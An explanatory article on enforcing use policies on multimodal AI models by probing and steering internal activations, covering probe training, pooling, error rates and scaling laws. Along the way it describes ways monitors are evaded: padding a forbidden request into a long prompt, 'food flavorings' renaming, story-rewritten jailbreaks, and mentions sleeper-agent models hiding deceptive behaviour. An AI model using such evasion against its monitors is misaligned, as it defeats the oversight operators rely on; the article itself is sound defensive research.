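# Enforcing policies on multimodal AI models by monitoring and steering their activations

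## What activation-based policy enforcement is

Activation-based policy enforcement applies written rules of use to an AI model by monitoring or changing the numbers the model computes internally. A model handles input and output as tokens, each of which is part of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce an answer. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. An operator, meaning whoever runs the model as a service, can read activations to detect a request or an answer that breaks the rules, and then block the exchange. The operator can also change the activations to make the model behave differently.

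Large developers already use activation monitoring on text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their results informed detectors now running in Google's Gemini models against cyber attacks. Anthropic describes a similar system, which it tried on a month of traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. But many current models are multimodal, meaning they take images or sound as well as text, and omni-modal models take text, images and audio in one input, often with video too. The evidence for multimodal and omni-modal models is much thinner.

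### From a photograph to an activation

Suppose someone photographs a shelf of chemical bottles, asks aloud "What could I make with these?" and types "Give me numbered steps." *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an open omni-modal model that is convenient for tracing this request because the description gives the counts.

The photograph goes to a vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors. The encoder cuts the picture into patches 16 pixels square, so a 512 by 512 photograph yields 1,024 patches, which a merging step reduces to 256. The speech goes to an audio encoder, which produces about 12.5 vectors per second, or about 75 for a six-second question. An adapter, a small network, then converts each vector to the width the language model works with. In another omni-modal model, *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), the image encoder's vectors have 1,152 numbers and the audio encoder's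 have 1,024, and the adapters bring both to 4,096. The model splits the typed line into word pieces and looks up a vector for each in a table, without using an encoder. All the vectors then go into one sequence of about 340 tokens, perhaps six of them from the typed line.

These counts vary a lot between models. The audio encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces 25 vectors per second, twice Nemotron's rate. Google's Gemma 4 models can use from 70 to 1,120 tokens for an image (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoders and projects raw image patches and 40-millisecond slices of sound directly into the language model's vector space. By the figures in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a photograph of about 645,000 pixels takes 280 tokens in this model, and the six-second question would take 150. The missing encoders matter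 more for enforcement than the counts do, because there is no encoder output to read and any recognition of the bottles has to happen inside the language model's own layers.

From here on, photograph, speech and text go through the same machinery. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues set out this picture in 2021, and *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) condenses it into two equations:

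$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream, the $h$ are attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and $m$ is a small network (an MLP) that works on each token separately. Because nothing overwrites the stream wholesale, it serves as a channel between layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found early layers writing features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers reading them out. By the middle of the stack, then, the vector at the typed word "steps" can carry information that came from the photograph. (Nemotron's language model is a hybrid, with another mechanism in place of attention in some layers, but the adding works the same way.)

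After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. So the tokens in the answer have activations too, which depend on all the tokens before them.

An operator can read activations as they leave the encoder, after the adapter, or in the residual stream after any layer, and can change them at much the same places. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer near the middle of the model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, distinguishes altering a layer's whole output from altering only what the MLP adds to the residual stream. It also reports that some of these models bypass the standard layer code when they run, so an edit attached to that code has no effect.

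All of this requires running the model oneself, with software that exposes its internals. The widely used serving program vLLM does not expose them, but *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that does, with a "passive" form for monitoring and an "active" form for intervening. Monitoring means reading activations without affecting the model's computation, while intervening means changing them as the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Cutting off an answer after reading a high score still counts as monitoring, even though the user gets a different result.

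### Policies and violations

A policy is a written rule about what a model may be asked or may do. A developer, operator or regulator can set it. The Gemma Team says Google's policies aim to prevent harmful content in five areas: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Categories like these are too broad to enforce as they stand. Anthropic gives a more specific example, in which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, the nerve agents and similar substances on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

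A violation is a particular input, output or action that the rule forbids. Whether the request about the shelf is a violation depends on the labels on the bottles, because neither the spoken question nor the typed line contains anything objectionable.

A detector can look for forbidden inputs, outputs or actions. A forbidden input is a request for the synthesis, which a detector can judge before the model has produced a word. Kramár and colleagues work only on inputs, specifically text prompts that ask for help with cyber attacks. A forbidden output is an answer that contains the synthesis, even if the question looked innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to write about reagents under the name "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a filter that read only answers. A forbidden action becomes possible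 when the model works as an agent, calling tools on someone's behalf. An agent might order a precursor from a supplier without writing a forbidden sentence, and the check has to come before the order goes out. One of Ko and colleagues' demonstrations makes this kind of check by scoring the probability that an agent is about to follow an instruction planted in a tool's result.

Forbidden inputs and forbidden outputs do not always occur together. If a model declines a request for a nerve agent, only the input is forbidden. Whoever writes the policy decides whether that counts as a violation, and two detectors for "chemical weapons" may well classify it differently.

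### The enforcement loop

Kramár and colleagues write the loop down for a single prompt. The model processes the prompt, and the system keeps the activations at one layer, one vector per token, as a matrix $X$. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, turns $X$ into a score $s(X)$ between 0 and 1. The system compares the score with a threshold $\tau$ and flags the prompt if

$$s(X) > \tau.$$

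If a prompt is flagged, the system intervenes, for example by refusing, running a classifier that uses more compute, or changing the activations. To monitor outputs, it has to repeat this process as the model generates its answer. Cunningham and colleagues compute a score at every token position, so the system can stop an answer after part of it has appeared on the user's screen.

*Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, a patent by Kawasaki and Davis that the security company HiddenLayer obtained in February 2026, applies the same loop to multimodal models. Its main claim describes encoding the input, capturing an intermediate layer's result, classifying it, and then either applying a remedy or answering normally. The patent's experiment is much narrower than the claim because it tested only text. The inventors ran 50,000 prompts through LLaMA 2 7B, a text-only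 model, and trained one classifier for each of its 32 layers to separate attacks from benign prompts. Average accuracy was above 99.9%. However, the attacks came from a contest in which entrants tried to make a model print one fixed sentence, while the benign prompts came from a general training collection, so the classifiers could have done well just by telling the two collections apart.

### Why read activations when filters exist

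Most operators could screen a model's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. The first argument for monitoring its activations instead is that this takes less computation. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, which used separate input and output classifiers, added 23.7% to the computation. Using activations adds almost nothing, because the model already computes them when it answers. Anthropic says its newer system, in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones on, adds roughly 1%. In earlier tests, Anthropic's researchers found that a method that reused the model's activations and added one layer's worth of computation did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%. They cautioned that nobody had yet attacked the activation-based method directly.

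The second argument is that activations reflect how the model has processed the input, which may not be apparent from the text. In its work on "sleeper agents", models with concealed bad behaviour, Anthropic suggested that activations might reveal a deceptive model even when its outputs look fine. A more everyday example is a request disguised as a riddle. The model has to solve the riddle to answer the request, so the solution plausibly shows up in the activations.

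This second argument is easy to overstate, because a filter outside the model can close the same gap. Anthropic's first remedy for the food-flavourings trick was an ordinary external classifier that read the answer together with the question. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but used about 50% more computation than the older filters. Anthropic also claims that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs are, but the figures from Kramár and colleagues only partly support this. On publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), their chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. On attacks that another model had rewritten as innocuous stories, the probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

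Monitoring activations could in principle let one detector cover text, images and audio, because inside the language model they are all vectors of the same width in the same sequence. A text filter cannot read the labels on bottles in a photograph, and an external filter that could would need its own encoders. However, a detector trained on typed requests may not respond to the same request in a photograph.

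### Concepts as directions

A detector can use this little compute only if violations leave a fairly simple pattern in the activations. Researchers usually assume that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. A toy model from the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. If the activations over many inputs about cats average $[0.8, 0, 0.35]$, that average serves as the cat direction. The score of a new activation is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the cat direction. An activation of $[0.9, 0.1, 0.4]$ then scores 0.86, and one of $[0.1, 0.9, 0.1]$ scores about 0.12.

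Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so they can represent many concepts at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a single vector scores high for tallness, symmetry, pyramid, peak and possibly Matterhorn. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by defining the activation as a sum, $h = \sum_i c_i$, with one vector $c_i$ for each concept present.

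Researchers call this empirical claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form looks false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, including for refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, but evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models.

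A probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes trained to distinguish white pieces from black were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers trained the same kind of probe to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. A policy category that seems natural to people could be similarly hard for a linear probe to detect, or the model could represent it along several directions, one for each type of context.

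The claim that a concept can be read along a direction is also separate from the claim that adding that direction changes the concept. In 2024 work that the survey discusses, Park and colleagues showed that the two are connected under a suitable way of measuring angles, but their proof covers only a model's last layer, and detectors often read the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, concept and dataset. Nearly all the supporting cases they list come from language models reading text, so anyone enforcing a policy on a multimodal model has to check linearity for that model and policy.

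### Counting errors

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are violations. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted exchanges that the detector wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of violations it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. More than half of the 189 flagged exchanges are permitted ones, even with a 1% false positive rate, because permitted exchanges are so much more common than violations. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives but let more violations through.

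AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three permitted cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many violations at a false positive rate that users would tolerate.

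Attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain forbidden output that succeed. It measures the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so if the detector misses a forbidden request but the model refuses it, the result is a false negative for the detector and a failed attack. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%. The rate depends on which attacks testers try, and when Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking the system, participants still found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions.

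## Probes: detecting a violation from activations

The simplest probe is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation. It scores a token the same way the cat direction scored an input in the three-neuron example. The hardest parts are choosing the examples to train it on and combining thousands of token scores into one score for a whole prompt or answer.

### Building a probe

To detect a kind of forbidden request, an operator collects examples of it and of permitted requests, then labels the violations 1 and the permitted requests 0. The operator runs every example through the model, saves the activations, and fits a classifier, called a probe, that predicts the label from them. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the operator can add or replace a probe without retraining the model.

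In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) followed these steps on text conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. They wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences. This is a broader target than most policies have. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied so heavily on particular words that a probe could have learned the vocabulary instead of the concept. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first, then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped anything from 4 to 7 as ambiguous. Finally, they ran a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words,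 and removed examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Recording activations requires choosing a layer. Each layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 numbers per token. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation. For each layer they compared, they trained a probe on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. The best layer can be much later. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes for false statements worked best 64 to 80% of the way through the Qwen2.5 models, a family of open language models. It seems safer to repeat the search for each model and policy than to reuse a layer that worked elsewhere.

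To fit the simplest probe, the operator looks for a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The score of an activation $x$, and the probability that the probe assigns to a violation, are

$$z = w^\top x + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a score of +4 to about 0.98 and a score of −4 to about 0.02. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss,

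$$\mathrm{BCE}(y,p) = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is the label. If an example is a violation and the probe gives it a probability of 0.98, the loss is about 0.02. If the probe gives it 0.02, the loss is about 4. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct answers, and training moves the weights to get rid of them.

Training a probe is quick once the activations are saved to disk. McKenzie and colleagues trained each of their probes in at most two hours on one GPU. On six text datasets from other sources, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they used as a classifier caught 55%.

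Filtering the training examples did not stop the probe from reacting to individual words either. It marked a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" changed the classification. It also failed on prompts that described something unethical in ethical language, such as a plea for "responsible money laundering". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance noticeably, so synthetic examples may be best treated as a starting point.

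### From many token scores to one score

A prompt has as many activations as it has tokens, and the system needs one number to compare with its threshold. The most obvious approach is to average. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the linear probe with mean pooling computes

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j .$$

(The constant $b$ shifts every score equally, so we omit it from here on.) Averaging works well if most tokens carry some evidence, but badly if a short forbidden passage sits inside a long permitted text.

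Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a forbidden passage of 20 tokens, and a probe scores each of those tokens +4 and each of the other 980 tokens −1. The mean score is (80 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.9. With a threshold of 0, the prompt passes even though the probe scored every token of the forbidden passage correctly. Someone could therefore evade this probe by pasting an unchanged request into a long document.

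The maximum of rolling means avoids this. It slides a window of $T$ tokens along the text, averages the scores inside the window at each position, and keeps the highest average:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=t-T+1}^{t} w^\top x_j .$$

With $T = 10$, at least one window falls entirely inside the forbidden passage, and the prompt scores +4. Adding another million harmless tokens would not lower that score.

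Taking the maximum over single tokens would also give +4 here, but it is more sensitive to noise. Suppose a harmless prompt has one stray token at +6 and all the others score −1. The single-token maximum is +6, which is enough for a false alarm, while the best ten-token window averages (6 − 9)/10 = −0.3, which is too low to cause one. False alarms are still possible with windows, and they are more likely in longer texts because each additional window is another chance of a high score.

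An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It has two weight vectors, $q$ for the importance of a token and $v$ for its score, and it takes a weighted average:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(v^\top x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q^\top x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q^\top x_k}} .$$

The weights $a_j$ always add up to 1. In the 1,000-token example, suppose each token in the forbidden passage gets 50 times the weight of a token outside it. The passage then has 1,000 units of weight against 980 for everything else, and the prompt scores about +1.5, so the attention probe detects the passage that the mean missed. But a long enough prompt still dilutes the passage. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of a million tokens, they have 1,000 units of weight against almost a million for everything else, and the score falls to about −1.

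The weights can also fall on the wrong words in short texts. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which "jammer" has a high score, but "research" and "purposes" get most of the weight, so the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes.

Even so, the attention probe did slightly better than the alternatives on their development data. Mean pooling and a variant that weights each token by its own score came close behind. Maximum-based probes were weaker except on a collection of medical dialogues, and a probe that used only the last token did poorly throughout. The researchers think this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Their texts were also at most 4,000 tokens long, which leaves less room for dilution. The case for a maximum is stronger for a policy that a single paragraph can break, such as one against explaining how to make a nerve agent.

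### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

All of these formulas can be applied after the prompt is complete. To stop a forbidden answer partway through, however, the probe needs to produce a usable score at every token. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., January 2026) presents a training method designed for this. It uses text exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and the model's answer, and aims to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

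Training is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction, but one continues with a synthesis while the other stays harmless. The introduction then appears once with label 1 and once with label 0. Applying the ordinary loss at every token would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the introduction, even though nothing in it breaks the policy.

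Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens,

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k},$$

so that an isolated spike cannot flag an exchange by itself. They also weight the loss at each position by how strongly the probe currently predicts a violation there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge 16} c_t \,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad c_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t' \ge 16} e^{\bar z_{t'}}} .$$

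(The full version divides $\bar z_t$ by a constant, the temperature, which controls how sharply the weights differ. They set it to 1.)

In an invented example, an exchange with the label 1 has 100 positions in the introduction that score −4 and 20 positions in the synthesis that score +3. If every position counted equally, the average loss would be about 3.4, nearly all of it from the introduction, and training would raise the scores of harmless text. With the softmax weights, the introduction has less than 0.5% of the total weight and the loss is about 0.07, so the probe can keep scoring the introduction as harmless while adding little to the loss.

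The softmax weighting penalizes false alarms much more heavily than equal weighting would. Suppose that in an exchange with the label 0, 119 positions score −4 and one scores +3. Equal weights would give a loss of about 0.04, because the mistake would be averaged with 119 correct scores. Under the softmax weights, the mistake has about 90% of the weight, and the loss is about 2.8. This fits how the system is used, since one high score is enough to cut off an answer.

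When the probe runs, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores. Wu and Wei, who rebuilt this probe for their own experiments, used

$$m_t = \tfrac{2}{17}\, z_t + \tfrac{15}{17}\, m_{t-1} .$$

Suppose the average has settled at −1 during a harmless opening, and the answer then turns to forbidden content whose tokens each score +4. The average passes a threshold of 0 at the second of these tokens and a threshold of +3 at the thirteenth. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets a little more of the answer appear before the system reacts.

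For each token, the system joins the activations from all the layers into one vector and applies a single linear probe to it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation required for a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe has 188,416 weights, each requiring one multiplication and one addition, so it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

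They attribute these dimensions to Gemma 3 27B, but McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which would bring the estimate to about 667,000. The separate classifier would still need about 12,000 times as much compute, so the argument holds with either set of dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Claude models to help with such weapons. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the smaller of two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and almost as well as the larger, which started from Claude Haiku 4.5. Reading fewer layers raised the attack success rate, as did removing either the smoothing or the weighted loss, and removing both raised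 it the most.

The probe's weakness was that it raised more false alarms than the fine-tuned classifiers on benign scientific requests. This difference does not show up at the shared 0.1% setting because ordinary chats rarely involve chemistry. In production, Anthropic uses the probe to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should check, so many of these false alarms lead to extra computation rather than a refusal.

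### Long prompts and the Gemini comparison

Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested text prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, a length at which dilution becomes severe. They built these prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. Some requests asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyber attack, and others were ordinary coding questions.

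They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the processors' memory. Training on long prompts as well meant constantly moving data in and out of memory, which made it 22 times as expensive. They wanted to know whether a better architecture could avoid that expense.

Their selected probe combines the attention probe with rolling windows. A small neural network first transforms each activation $x_j$ into a vector $y_j$. Ten attention heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$, then compute weighted averages inside windows of ten tokens. For one head, the score is

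$$f = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j} .$$

Dividing by the total weight inside the window makes this robust to length, because tokens outside the window don't affect its average, however much weight they have.

They compared the probes with Gemini models given a written instruction to classify each prompt, and scored both by a weighted error over nine test sets. False alarms on everyday traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare in real traffic, and 25 times as much as false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

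| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long everyday prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Attention-trained probe, scored by single-token maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
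| Selected probe (rolling attention) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The mean-pooled linear probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, as expected from the dilution example. The attention probe did little better on long attacks. Taking the maximum score over single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long everyday prompts, presumably because at least one of 900,000 tokens often scores high by chance. The selected probe avoided both the missed attacks and the false alarms, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

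The probe's weighted error of 2.64% is worse than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, but better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of the probe outperforms all three, but their own results give that variant an error of 2.50%, which also beats only Flash Lite. Still, they estimate that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, and most of the gaps among the best detectors are small compared with the uncertainty.

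The weighted error also doesn't show how much results differ between kinds of prompt. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations that turned malicious over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe wrongly flagged 7% of short, legitimate security questions, while Flash flagged 14%. An operator whose users are mostly security professionals might reasonably prefer the probe, even though Flash has the lower weighted error.

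Some of the differences between probes come from luck, because a probe starts training from random weights and different starting points can lead to different results. Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture 100 times and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median probe. Changing the architecture mattered much more. The median error was 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe and 2.5% for the best architecture. When they resampled the results, the selected probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time, but it beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, only about half the time. The evidence therefore favours this family of architectures but doesn't establish which member is best.

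Long prompts are also a particular challenge for probes. In further experiments on public datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe did very well. A more complex probe seems worthwhile mainly when real traffic differs from the training examples in length.

### How many labels a probe needs

An operator can't use these comparisons to predict how well a probe will work on a new model, or how many examples to label. Wu and Wei tried to make this predictable. They trained probes on 20 base models, which haven't had the later training that makes models follow instructions. The models came from five families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they varied the number of labelled examples from 32 to a million. They measured probe error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

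Existing datasets were too easy to show much about whether a probe had picked up the concept, because vocabulary alone would be enough for a high score. On 14 public safety datasets where Wu and Wei could run the check, a classifier that counted only words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. The all-layer probe of Cunningham and colleagues reached 0.90 on half of these datasets with only 32 labels.

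So they built six datasets of minimal pairs, each made up of two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, one pair contains the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and a false version that replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. In the general-harm dataset, one pair contains a request for a printer that produces passable twenty-pound notes and a matching request about stage money. The other four datasets cover agreement with false claims, jailbreaks, instructions planted in data that an agent reads, and violations of written policies.

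Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones makes it harder for a probe to exploit giveaway words, but some remain. While Claude wrote the general-harm pairs, a program tracked words that appeared too often on one side. Even so, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. A round of editing reduced that surplus to 7,377, out of roughly half a million pairs.

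With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe fell steadily as the model grew. For factual truth on the Qwen2.5 models, the fitted law is

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between chance and this floor:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}},$$

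where $D$ is the number of labels. The fraction on the right is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe still has to cover. It equals 1 with no labels, and shrinks faster for a larger model because of the $\sqrt{N}$.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels. The floor is $0.15 \times 7^{-0.22} \approx 0.098$, which leaves a distance of 0.402 from chance. Since $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the fraction is $3400/(3400 + 26{,}500) \approx 0.114$. The predicted error is therefore

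$$0.098 + 0.402 \times 0.114 \approx 0.14 .$$

In about 14% of random pairs of a false and a true statement, the probe would rank the true one as more likely to be false. Labelling a million examples instead of 10,000 would lower this predicted error rate only to 9.8%. Keeping the 10,000 labels and moving to the 72-billion-parameter model would lower it to about 7.5%.

The law is only approximate. It predicted an error of 0.14 for the 7-billion-parameter model at 10,000 labels, but the model needed about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15. Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, the typical deviation from the law was 0.03 and the largest was 0.115. The law's constants also differ between model families. Doubling the model size reduced the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3, so an operator has to refit the law on a few smaller models of the same family. When Wu and Wei did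 this to predict the next larger model's error at the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases.

The number of labels also affects which probe to use. The all-layer probe has about 100,000 weights on the 7-billion-parameter model, while a probe that reads only the last token at one layer has 3,584. With few labels, the last-token probe tends to do better because it has fewer weights to fit. For detecting truth on the 32-billion-parameter model, fits on the smaller models predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and the measured figure was 9,100. An operator with a few hundred labelled violations might therefore do better with the last-token probe, at least on short examples like these.

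The policy-violation task comes closest to what an operator would want. Each pair shows the same content with two different policy clauses, only one of which forbids it. One example is a request for help hacking a former partner's social media account, along with an answer. This violates a clause on cybercrime but not one on physical harm. A probe that only detects harm cannot distinguish the two cases, because the content is equally harmful in both.

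The size law fitted this task more loosely, with measured errors an average of 0.016 from the fitted line, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five tasks. Wu and Wei suspect the cause is the labels, which come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language models acting as judges. Size also helped less than on any other task, with each doubling multiplying the error by 0.89. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 11,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and about 220,000 to reach 0.10. No model reached 0.05, even with a million labels.

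It is unclear how much of that remaining error comes from the probe, because a correct score would still count as wrong if a judge mislabeled the example. The set-up also differs from ordinary use, because every example includes the clause and asks whether the content violates it. A user's message normally contains no policy, so a deployed probe would have to learn the policy's boundary from its training examples.

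Wu and Wei, Kramár and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues all tested only text. Four of Wu and Wei's models are from the Gemma 4 family, which also accepts images, and some of their harmful requests come from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark for multimodal models, but they used only its text. Wu and Wei's fitted constants therefore give no estimate of how many labelled photographs or recordings a probe would need.

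## Turning a written policy into a detector

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples it trains on. If an operator labels the sets "harmful" and "harmless", the probe learns to detect harm in general, or some feature that tends to accompany harm in those examples. A written policy is more specific. Its clauses have conditions and exceptions, and its owner revises it from time to time.

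*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) gives an example from banking. One version of a rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Another version swaps the limits. Suppose the bank runs the simplified checks on an account that holds $2,500.

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
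|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 retail, $5,000 institutional | Violation | Permitted |
| Limits of $5,000 retail, $1,000 institutional | Permitted | Violation |

The same conduct breaks one version of the rule and satisfies the other, although it is no more harmful under one than the other. To get all four cases right, a detector has to identify the account type, find its limit and compare the balance with that limit.

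### Detecting harm and detecting a breach

Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of four cases like this one, covering areas such as data protection, health privacy and finance. A program computed the labels from the numbers. Every rule and every scenario appears equally often with each label, so a detector that uses only the rule or only the scenario does no better than chance.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four cases right |
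|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, safety classifiers that never receive the rule | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, a classifier that does receive it | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe trained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering with one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get all four cases right in 6.25% of sets. Several detectors score lower because a detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict under both versions, so it can never get all four right. The method in the last row was tested on only 40 of the 200 sets and uses much more computation. Its result shows that the task is solvable, but not that written-out reasoning is the only way to solve it.

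Existing compliance tests do not reveal this weakness. Sadhu and colleagues also built their own probe from the difference between average activations on compliant and violating texts, and tested it in 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with the rule deleted. Its AUROC fell to 0.563 when they kept the rule but deleted the scenario. They call this insensitivity to the rule "rule blindness".

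Giving a detector the rule does not necessarily fix the problem. Latent Policy Guard correctly identifies the violated clause's position in a list of policies 91 to 95% of the time. But replacing that clause with its permissive version changed the verdict in only 7.1% of the cases the guard had flagged.

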